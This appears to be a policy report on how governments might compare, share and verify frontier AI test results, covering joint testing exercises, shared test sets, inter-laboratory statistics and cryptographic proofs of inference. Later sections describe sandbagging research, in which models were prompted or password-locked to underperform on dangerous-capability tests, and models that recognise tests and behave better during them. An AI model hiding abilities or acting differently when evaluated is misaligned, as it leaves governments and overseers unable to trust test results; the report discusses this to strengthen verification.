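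The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), followed in June and shows why it helps to score correctness and safety separately. In Singapore's runs of one scenario, two models completed the task perfectly every time but never handled the data completely safely.

The Network has since moved towards writing guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July meeting in Seoul, mentions plans for more guidance but no fourth joint exercise.

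### Rivals testing open-weight models separately

In the least demanding form of level 3, two governments separately test a model whose developer has published its weights. Each can download the model, test it on its own machines and publish what it finds, without a joint exercise, a signed agreement or any contact with the other. To make the results comparable, each has to publish its settings and the exact version it tested, including any compression of the weights, which can change a model's scores. The two can confirm that they hold identical files by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the files.

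CAISI has tested several Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which it and AISI found to trail the leading US models at hacking. Officials in Beijing who suspect an American agency of wanting that result can repeat the test when a model's weights are public, as DeepSeek's are. Chinese institutions could also test American open-weight models such as Llama, using platforms like the Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass, but the strongest American models are closed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1, so a Chinese institute could not test it even as an ordinary customer. At present, CAISI can examine the best Chinese open-weight models in much more depth than a Chinese institute can examine the best American models.

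### What it means when two testers agree

If two institutes test a model separately and get the same result, that result is unlikely to be due to a mistake by one of them. It is also unlikely to be due to one of them lying, unless the other colluded. How much more the agreement shows depends on what the two tests had in common.

Suppose two tests each have a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If they fail independently, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each test's 20% comes from a flaw they share, both will miss it about 11% of the time, so adding the second test cuts the chance of missing the danger by less than half.

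The Network's exercises contained flaws of this kind. The instructions for one Intercode exercise referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this error for four failures in ten attempts. In another exercise, both models failed all ten attempts because the agent needed a file from the internet that it could not reach from inside the test environment. A search of the Intercode logs found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. More capable models might have found a way around them. Institutes that ran the same faulty exercises would have agreed with each other and still underestimated the models.

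Countries can also share graders. South Korea and Singapore built separate environments but used the same AI model as the grader, and in both countries it disagreed with human checkers on 18% of the safety verdicts they sampled. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise but still had some influence on it, because the participants used CAISI's version of Cybench. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could mislead every tester at once.

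Comparing notes also weakens the evidence, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX reviews. In the 2024 pilot, the repair made Singapore's score more accurate, but it was no longer independent confirmation of the American score. Each institute could preserve that independence by recording its method and first score before seeing the others', and publishing any correction next to the original. The pilot's participants suggested registering methods in advance.

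This suggests that rivals could learn more from reaching the same result than allies do. AISI and CAISI share software, exchange methods and often work with the same companies. If CAISI and a Chinese institute reached the same conclusion using their own tasks and graders, fewer shared errors could explain it. The advantage would be smaller if both relied on the same public test collections, which is likely because those are the easiest to obtain.

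Agreement between testers that a model is dangerous is much stronger evidence than agreement that it is safe. When two institutes report that a model completed a network attack, each has a record of the attack that others can inspect, and even one genuine success shows that the model is capable of it. When both report that the model could not complete the attack, they may have used the same weak prompts or stopped too early. Governments will probably be more eager to announce agreement that a model is safe, however.

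### Open weights and privileged access

Parallel testing of open-weight models requires very little from governments. A country that doubts a foreign result can rerun the test if the method is public, so it hardly needs to trust the foreign institute's honesty. It still has to judge whether the institute tried hard enough, because repeating a weak test won't show that it was weak. Reciprocity is unnecessary because the developer has already released the model to everyone. Either country can stop testing at any time, and it loses nothing by stopping if it used its own staff and tests. Nobody can recall the weights or the published results, but no government gave up a secret to obtain them. The United States and China can already do this form of level 3 testing without any agreement.

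Sharing pre-release tests of a closed model is much harder. Both governments need the developer's consent, and each has to trust the other with commercial secrets and possibly with a version that has no safeguards. According to eWeek, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. Few companies would give such material to a rival power's institute. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, so only the two institutes can check each other's results, and only if the developer gives both the same version. Reciprocal access is also difficult to arrange because companies own the models. A government offering access to a closed American model in exchange for access to a Chinese one would first have to persuade or compel the developer.

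Developers can easily end such access. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI before release. An excluded institute keeps what it learned from testing earlier models, but it loses its best chance to have faults fixed before launch.

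## From 2025: Shared test sets and common rules of measurement

South Korea and Singapore got very different scores from the same AI agents, partly because each had built its own test environment. A reference dataset (level 4) removes that source of disagreement. If testers run identical items and their scores still differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from how they run the test.

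Governments have partly reached this level. Since late 2025, Network members have agreed on written rules for measuring AI models, but they have not announced a standing set of test items that they all use.

### A new name and eight practices

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a notice of 9 December, announced that the group had dropped "safety" from its name and that Britain would coordinate it. Dropping the word probably made agreement easier, since governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to measure it.

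The two leading members described the network's purpose differently. The British minister spoke of public trust, which he hoped would help people adopt AI. On the American side, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", an aim that makes Chinese membership unlikely.

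In February 2026 the Network published what the members had agreed, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should

- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its everyday performance;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
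- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and how far they apply outside the test;
- consider other languages and cultures.

Hardly any tester would object to the points the members agreed on. The members could not settle five harder questions: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what to prioritize when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

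By July, individual members had published answers to several of these questions. According to UK AISI, the French institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a result would change, and to start with light tests. Canada argued for openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous or easily spoiled material. Each answer is one member's view, and the Network has not adopted any of them as common policy.

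### What the 2026 guidance settles

Two weeks before the Network published its list, CAISI released its own draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers to a fixed set of questions. CAISI invited comments until 31 March 2026, including on which practices were already established and which were only emerging.

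The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July explicitly builds on the draft and refers readers to it for detail on many points. Other governments are therefore adopting a good deal of American practice, much as testers who use Inspect adopt British practice.

Some of the Network's rules would matter a lot to two institutes trying to explain why their scores differ. Each version of a test should carry a number, so that nobody compares version 1.0 with version 1.1 by accident. Testers should keep complete logs, including those of the AI grader, and record which company hosted the model, because the same model can have noticeably different abilities on different hosts. A model's answers can also vary between runs, even when its randomness setting is zero. The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which testers write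 down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working with the model.

The Network's document does not, however, explain how to build a test. It also excludes tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It leaves most problems specific to agents to other publications. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, falls outside its main scope, as do most of the Network's own joint exercises of 2025. UK AISI reports that the members will turn to agents next.

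### How laboratories find out whether they measure alike

Physical measurement has had this problem for much longer. A chemist can check an instrument against a reference material, such as a solution with a known lead content. Laboratories check one another through comparison rounds, in which they all measure the same object, often by passing it from one to the next, and each reports a value and an uncertainty.

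*Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement from the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), set common rules for these rounds. The directors of national measurement institutes signed it in Paris on 14 October 1999. The CIPM's specialist committees choose "key comparisons", which test the main techniques in each field, and calculate a reference value from the results. A public database lists each institute's deviation from that value and the uncertainty of that deviation. An institute that cannot resolve a large deviation must either withdraw the measuring service concerned or state a larger uncertainty.

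The arrangement has two parts, and an institute may sign only the first. Under part one, institutes recognise the results of the comparisons, which corresponds roughly to level 4. Under part two, they accept each other's measurement certificates, which is closer to level 5. The institutes had done much of the measuring beforehand, because the arrangement could use comparisons going back to about 1988.

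Institutes do not all have to take part in the same round, because those that join both a regional and a worldwide round connect the two. Singapore's AI institute could in principle run one comparison with Britain and another with a Chinese laboratory, which would link two testers that never exchange anything directly. The comparison between those two would be less certain with a single link than with several.

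The reference value would be harder to copy. CIPM allows its committees to do without one in exceptional cases and to compare institutes in pairs. AI institutes would probably have to do this routinely, because nobody knows independently how many tasks a model can solve. An average of their scores would be a poor substitute when the aim is to find a model's maximum ability, because the institute furthest above the average might simply be the best at elicitation.

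Rivals take part in this system. *CIPM MRA participants*, a list from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), shows that China's National Institute of Metrology and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, have both belonged since the first day. Iran and Israel are members too. By the end of 2025, 258 institutes had joined and the database held 2,010 comparisons, according to BIPM. Comparing kilograms reveals few secrets, which probably makes it easier for rivals to take part.

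### 84 tasks against 104

Calibration laboratories often judge a comparison by the normalised error:

*E* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, so the range it gives around a result should contain the true value about 95% of the time. *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network of chemistry laboratories, gives the usual pass mark as an *E* below 1. If two laboratories have stated their uncertainties correctly and their errors are independent, *E* will still exceed 1 by chance in about one in 20 comparisons.

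Suppose two institutes run the same model on the same 200 tasks. The first records 84 successes and the second 104. The standard error of a count is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of tasks and *p* the share solved. That gives about 7.0 and 7.1 tasks, so the expanded uncertainties are about 14.0 and 14.1, and

*E* = 20 / √(14.0² + 14.1²) ≈ 1.0

The result is borderline, and an assessor with only the two totals could conclude little more. But the institutes also know which tasks the model solved in each place.

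| | Solved at the second institute | Not solved at the second institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved at the first institute** | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| **Not solved at the first institute** | 24 | 92 | 116 |
| **Total** | 104 | 96 | 200 |

On 172 tasks the two agree. All the evidence about a difference between them is in the other 28, which split 24 to 4. With *b* and *c* for those two numbers, the standard error of the difference is

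√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) = √(28 − 400/200) ≈ 5.1

The gap of 20 tasks is therefore about 3.9 standard errors. If the two setups were equally good, each of the 28 disputed tasks would be equally likely to favor either setup, and a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 4 would occur by chance only about once in 5,600 times. The setups almost certainly differ, unless something like a server fault spoiled many of one institute's runs together.

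The first calculation missed this because it used the wrong kind of uncertainty. Much of the standard error of 7 tasks reflects luck in the choice of tasks, because another 200 might have been easier or harder. That luck matters for predicting how the model will do on new tasks, but not for comparing the two institutes' results, since both used the same 200. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction between the uncertainty of an estimate and the variation between repeated runs.

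Common advice on reading AI scores can therefore mislead institutes that compare their methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers might look better, but the ministry warns that there may be no statistical reason to think so, because the intervals overlap. This caution is sensible for a reader who has only the totals. In the example of the 200 tasks, however, the difference is real even though the intervals overlap (35–49% and 45–59%).

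Institutes have to exchange results task by task to make the paired comparison. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues in its title for a general requirement to release such data. The first institute also learns which transcripts to read, namely those for the 24 tasks that only the second institute's setup solved.

*Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022) describes another weakness of the normalised error, found in comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. An unstable test object or an erratic laboratory increases the uncertainty, which makes *E* smaller, so a bad comparison is easier to pass. A short AI test would have the same effect. If the institutes had scored the same 42% and 52% on only 50 tasks, *E* would have been 0.5, well within the passing range. Frahm and Wright favour rules that allow a third verdict,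 "inconclusive", which would have applied to some results that had passed. AI institutes should probably adopt that verdict from the start, because it is easy to announce agreement on a small test as a success.

### Why a shared test set wears out

AI test items lose value with use, unlike a steel weight, which stays the same when a laboratory in another country handles it. Some test items are also too dangerous to share at all.

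Leaks are the best-known problem, since later models may train on any questions that reach the internet. Test authors can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to find and filter out the questions, but this works only if developers cooperate. ISED adds that a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so it thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the questions would reduce the risk substantially. A model with internet access may also look up the answers during the test.

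Leaks do limited damage at level 4 because the purpose is to compare testers, who can use an old open-weight model whose weights no longer change. Questions written after the model's release cannot have been in its training data, however widely they circulate later. But an old model is a poor substitute for a new one. An institute could match its partners' results perfectly on a model from 2024 and still not know how to get the best performance from the latest agents.

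A test is saturated when the leading models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Saturation also spoils comparisons between testers. If a model solves 195 of 200 tasks even with clumsy prompts, a careless institute and a careful one will report nearly the same figure. Harder tasks postpone the problem, but they take longer to write and check.

Other items are too hazardous to circulate freely, so ISED would share them only with vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else would get an account of how the dataset was made and checked, perhaps with some invented examples. That is enough to judge a report, but not enough for a foreign institute to run the test itself.

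The last problem is that whoever holds the hidden items gains an advantage. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed exam for AI models, lists privileged access among the main risks and would limit it to a small committee with conflict-of-interest rules. The temptation to misuse this access is greater between governments. An institute that holds the items could tell its own country's developers what to prepare for, or choose topics on which it expects foreign models to do badly. It could also tune its own prompts on the items for months and then appear to be the more skilful tester.

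### Rotation, custody, stand-ins and fingerprints

The simplest answer to leaks is to replace the items regularly. For some subjects, a computer can generate the replacements. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, generates its 1,200 hidden questions from a secret key, and if they leak, a new key produces a new set. Simulated company networks and experts' biology questions are harder to replace. New items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so successive editions of a test need to share some items, or the institutes will mistake a change in difficulty for a change in the model or the tester.

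A third party can also keep the test items, and ISED recommends impartial bodies for this role, including the Network's institutes. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of this kind, AITE (NIST, 2026). Organisations submit private datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST describes itself as a neutral third party, which is reasonable between two companies, but a Chinese institute would be unlikely to see an American government agency that way.

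Two governments that accept no third party could split custody of the test set. Each would write half of the items and keep them secret until the day of the test, when both institutes would run the whole set. If one government had leaked its items to its developers, their model should do better on that government's half. Suppose it solves 70 of 100 items there and 50 of 100 on the other half, a gap of almost three standard errors. The first half might merely be easier, so the institutes would also need to run models from other countries. If those models scored about the same on both halves, a difference in difficulty would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

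A more technical form of custody keeps the test questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the tester. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that does this by running the test on hardware with encrypted memory and using software rules to control what each party can see. In its first live trial, the system tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private version of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. In another trial, Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

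This seems the most promising of the custody arrangements, and a government institute has now used it on a closed commercial model. But the guarantee depends on the hardware and on whoever set it up. Google Cloud engineers contributed to a trial of a Google model, and a rival government might want more independence than that. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. The teams in the Network's pilot traced its 2024 discrepancies by reading the transcripts together, and two institutes that could see only scores would have had to guess at the causes.

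Harmless stand-ins avoid the problem of dangerous test items. Institutes can compare how they test a model on an ordinary laboratory procedure instead of the preparation of a pathogen. The results are weak evidence of whether a model can build a weapon, but stand-ins are better suited to level 4, where the institutes want to learn about one another. However, models rarely refuse harmless requests, so the exercise would not show whether an institute has the important skill of getting past a refusal. A weak tester may underestimate a dangerous model precisely because it lacks that skill.

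An institute can use a cryptographic fingerprint to prove that it did not change its hidden test items. Before the test, it runs the file of items through a hash function such as SHA-256 and publishes the resulting 64-character code. Changing even one comma in the file would produce a completely different code. After the test, the institute shows the file to its partner, who recomputes the code and checks that it matches the published one.

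*PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data markets, defines the two properties that such a commitment needs. The commitment must be binding, so that nobody can later produce a different file that matches the code, and hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash can fail to hide a short question, because an outsider can hash a guess and check whether the codes match. Adding random characters before hashing prevents this. *LLM Olympiad* proposes instead encrypting the whole archive and publishing the hash of the encrypted version.

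An institute has to keep a test's grading fixed as well as its questions. *MedPhysBench* publishes one fingerprint for the contents of its 1,200 hidden items and others for the software that contains their wording and the grader. Without the software fingerprints, its makers could secretly change how they mark the answers while keeping the questions the same.

Fingerprints are easy to produce, and two institutes that distrust each other could start using them immediately. However, they prove only that a file has not changed. An institute could publish a valid fingerprint and then give the questions to a friendly developer. It could also publish fingerprints of ten different test sets and reveal only the set with the most convenient result, so the partners should agree on a single set in advance. Once the file is opened for inspection, its questions are no longer secret and the institute needs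 new ones.

### Sets that several countries have used

The closest thing to a government-built reference dataset is the collection of more than 6,000 translated prompts from the Network's exercise in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

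The collection is of limited use for checking testers because only two of the ten languages were tested by more than one institute. Translation also changed some of the items. Having several institutes test the same language with the same markers would give the cleanest comparison, but it would lose the local knowledge that made the exercise worthwhile.

South Korea and Singapore could next turn their 11 office scenarios into a reference dataset by running identical copies of them. This would show how much of the gap between their scores disappears when the test environment is the same.

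Institutes can also use public test sets from elsewhere, such as Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. NIST used it with two other public tests to study 22 frontier models and found that a more elaborate statistical method often gave a more precise estimate of the uncertainty in their scores. Public sets are easy to share with anyone, including a rival, but they are also the most likely to have leaked into models' training data.

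### Level 4 under the four questions

The amount of trust needed at level 4 depends almost entirely on the test items. Harmless questions and an open-weight model require very little, because each institute can inspect and run everything itself. Hidden items require institutes to trust whoever holds them, and fingerprints and split custody reduce that need but do not remove it. Hazardous items require a government to trust the other side not to leak them or learn from them, and few governments will trust a rival that far.

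Reciprocity matters more here than at the lower levels because an institute can publish its methods on its own, but a comparison needs at least two participants. Both sides also have to share their results task by task, and an institute that performed badly may be reluctant to show a rival which tasks it struggled with. As with observer visits, an exchange that is equal in number can still be unfair.

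Level 4 is strongest on verification, because either institute can rerun any disputed task on the same frozen model and read the transcript. But this verifies only how the other institute tested on that occasion, when it might have assigned its best staff and given them a budget that ordinary tests never get. Surprise rounds would help, as would comparing the logs with those from the institute's routine work.

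Leaving is easy under the 1999 arrangement, which requires six months' notice. BIPM records that Cuba's institute stayed out from January 2022 until it returned in October 2024. An AI institute that left a comparison would still have its own tests and staff, but it could not take back the items it had shared. Harmless items lose most of their value within a few years as models improve and the questions leak, but the knowledge in a hazardous item lasts much longer.

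Two rival governments could begin with new, harmless test items and an old open-weight model, publish digital fingerprints of both so that each side can confirm it is using the same versions, and exchange results for each task. This would show them whether their measurements agree when the material isn't sensitive. They would have to repeat the exercise often, because agreement on one generation of models is weak evidence of agreement on the next.

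## From 2025: Proposals to accept foreign AI test results, and ways to check them

Two institutes that get matching scores on a shared test set know that they measure alike. Under equivalence recognition (level 5), one of them would then stop testing and accept the other's result. As of December 2026, no government appears to have promised this for frontier models. There are a few short proposals, and much more research on how a country could check a result it did not produce.

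### Three proposals, none of them detailed

The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024) suggested that a model tested by one institute could "gain credibility across the entire network", which would save developers the cost of repeated tests. Credibility would not give the results legal effect, however, and officials who found a report credible could still order their own. Exporters of radios and medicines had the same motive in the 1990s, and it has since grown stronger. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Her examples include a G7 project under Japan and a classified benchmarking process that the United States has run since June 2026. The classified process would be a poor candidate for recognition, because a foreign government that received only the verdict could not check it against the evidence.

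In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) sorted possible joint work between the EU's AI Office and Britain's AISI by how closely the two should cooperate, and put "Mutually recognise evaluation results" in the closest category. They would keep tests that need sensitive information or deep access separate. They also suggested agreeing on who evaluates which systems, and having both bodies interpret the same results separately when a method is uncertain. This division of labour is sensible, but the table entry on recognition is only four words long, with no procedure or exit clause. Recognition would also have run in one direction at the time, because AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025 and the AI Office had evaluated none.

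The third proposal concerns the common standard on which recognition is normally based. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that might write one. It assigns testing and measurement standards, including safety thresholds, to the allied countries that signed the Seoul Declaration. For a group that includes both the United States and China, it recommends process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. A worldwide group would have the most legitimacy but would be slow, and the main international committee on AI standards typically revises its texts every five years. If the paper is right, allies could write the testing standards that recognition needs, but the United States and China would have to start with process standards.

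*Safer together* warns that a partner may stop cooperating, which is a risk in any recognition agreement. A partner may also keep cooperating but change its purpose. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how Washington moved from AI governance to deregulation and renamed its institute within a year. A country that had closed its own testing programme to rely on the American one would still have had a partner, but perhaps one that no longer looked for the same dangers.

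### What could a foreign result replace?

The 1998 EU–US agreement worked for radios because European law required a specific assessment before sale, and the agreement let an American laboratory carry it out. Frontier models rarely face such a requirement.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess the risks and document its work. No outside body has to approve the model before it goes on sale, so there is no EU approval that a foreign one could replace. A company can include an AISI report in its documentation, and the AI Office can decide how much weight to give it.

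Article 39 of the Act lets an assessment body in a country outside the EU do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets equivalent requirements. But these bodies certify certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people from their faces, and have no role in approving general-purpose models. Article 92 is more promising because it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. However, experts appointed from a foreign institute would be working as the Commission's contractors, so the Commission would not be accepting the institute's own results.

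China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The assessment deals largely with a model's output, including political content, so a British finding about network attacks would cover little of what Chinese officials have to check.

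US federal law does not require developers to test their models. The commitments that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 are voluntary, and the bills that would go further were still pending in early December. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. That would create a decision that a foreign test result could inform or replace. California already has a binding law, SB 53. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, summarise it as requiring developers to assess systemic risks, show that they followed safety standards and disclose substantial modifications. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California implements it to matter well beyond the state. But SB 53, like the AI Act, makes the developer responsible for this work.

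These rules depend heavily on self-reporting by companies, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says is no replacement for external oversight. The rules also make recognition lopsided because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, the AI Office can investigate breaches of the law and AISI cannot. The EU could therefore incorporate British results into its procedures, but Britain has no comparable procedure for using European results.

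### Claude Mythos: reliance without recognition

Governments already rely on each other's tests without any agreement to do so. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to it, according to CEPA. AISI published its evaluation within a week. Without that evaluation, other governments would have had only the company's claims, because they could not read the American assessments.

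According to CEPA's commentary, AISI warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI's result on The Last Ones shows only that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated company network with no defenders. An official who read only the commentary would have overestimated what that test showed.

No government had to act on the report, and AISI has no power to make one act. This kind of reliance takes little time or money, and each country can decide how far to discount the result, but it gives those countries no rights. Countries that relied on AISI were also relying on Anthropic's goodwill and, as it turned out, on the White House. When AISI lost early access to new American models that September, those countries lost their source too, and a formal recognition agreement with Britain would not have prevented this.

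### Four claims behind one number

A government would have to believe four things before accepting a foreign report that a closed model reached step 17 of the attack.

Anyone who accepts a foreign institute's test results must trust that the institute tested the model that the public will use. Ristea and Mavroudis show how hard this is to check from outside. From March to May 2026 they sent the same question to six OpenAI model names, with every setting held constant, and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify its configuration. Four of the names included a date that was supposed to fix them to one version. Across 69,600 replies, each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. A new code may reflect only a change of server or software with no effect on safety, so outsiders cannot tell from the codes whether the model itself has changed. Models can also change while their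 names stay the same, as when an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o unusually flattering and OpenAI reversed it within four days.

The second claim is that the institute ran the stated test and reported it in full. Ansari examined four large cloud and AI providers and found that three produced evaluation reports for customers. None of the three signed the results cryptographically, so readers have to rely on the honesty of whoever compiled them.

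The third claim is that the elicitation was adequate, since a record can be honest and complete even when the test was weak.

The last claim is that being tested did not change the model's behaviour. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and experiments on it give reason for caution about accepting results from abroad. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide specific abilities unless the user supplied a password. A developer, or a government with influence over one, could lock a model in this way before giving it to a foreign institute. A model might also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

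A tester can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, if the provider shows it. Ansari found that OpenAI exposed only summaries, while Anthropic offered the raw text, a summary or neither. Even the raw text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Retraining is a stronger check. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore an ability locked behind a password. But few developers would let a foreign government retrain their models.

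*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of checking such claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers, on 24 November. Inspections and repeat tests fit most naturally under oversight, while fingerprints and cryptographic proofs fit under proof. Protected hardware and monitoring equipment in data centres count here as infrastructure. The table gives a rough judgement of what each method could establish if it worked as intended.

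| Method | Right model | Stated test | Adequate elicitation | Same behaviour outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Repeat test | With the same weights | Yes | If the second tester tries harder | Partly, with retraining |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Yes, for a file | No | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | For the model's replies | No | No |
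| Protected hardware | Yes | If it also runs the test software | No | No |
| Network monitoring | Yes, with reruns | Partly | No | No |

The last two columns explain most of the difficulty with level 5. A perfect cryptographic proof could show that a sandbagging model really gave a bad answer.

### Oversight: inspectors and repeat tests

A government could begin with the kind of study audit that chemical regulators use. Its inspectors would visit the foreign institute, choose some of the ten attempts at random, and read their complete logs. They would then rerun those attempts on the same configuration and compare the results task by task. Finally, they would spend a fixed amount of time trying to beat the reported score with their own prompts. If they got from step 17 to step 28 in a week, the government would learn that the institute's tests had understated what the model could do, which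 a signature would not reveal.

All of this is possible with present technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. But few states want to grant that access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency–security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to prove its compliance will make it less secure. That belief may well be correct for a cyberattack test.

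Repeat runs can also show whether a particular model wrote a particular text. A language model picks each token partly at random, but if both sides use the same random seed, a rerun should give nearly the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method of this kind that can detect whether a provider has compressed the weights to four bits. Within 300 tokens, it scores above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is guessing. A related method compares the model's internal activations and needs as few as two tokens.

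Activation checks have a loophole, however. A dishonest provider can write any text, run the model over it, and submit the matching activations. The check therefore proves only that someone could have run the text through the model, not that the model wrote it. Each rerun also requires a verifier with a trusted copy of the weights. This is easy for an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to let the verifier work on its premises or at a site that both sides trust.

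### Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

The easiest proof is a hash of the weights, like the fingerprints for hidden test items. An inspector can compare the hash of the tested file with that of the file on the developer's server. The technology is mature, but the developer may not be using that file to serve the public, and a matching hash doesn't verify the filters and system prompts around the model.

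Outsiders can try to recognise a model from its answers instead. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a tool that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. It needs no cooperation from the developer, so it is attractive for checking a rival. However, telling two models apart is easier than noticing that one model has changed slightly, and a provider that knows the questions can tune a new version to answer them like the old one.

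Cryptographic methods can do better in principle. In Lawfare's general description, one party runs agreed code on its private data and shares only the result, in a way that lets another party confirm that the right code ran on the right data. For a language model, the private data are the weights.

The practical problem with cryptographic proofs has been the time they take. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put it at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose a faster check in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals only a few randomly chosen entries. This gives a weaker guarantee, which rests on statistical differences between models.

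Another of their protocols might suit two rivals. Two servers run the same computation, and if their answers differ, a referee determines which is right. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. In the usual form of such a protocol, the referee repeatedly halves the disputed stretch until one step remains, then checks that step, so a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. The protocol requires at least one server to be honest and both to have the model's weights.

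Full proofs improved sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic and academic partners released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
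2. For each reply, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The researchers tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The new system needs about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, whereas the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

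This superseded an assessment Ansari had made less than two months earlier, in September. He had put such proofs in a category he defined as roughly five to ten years from readiness, because the overhead for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. But FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally, so nobody will soon attach a proof to every public reply.

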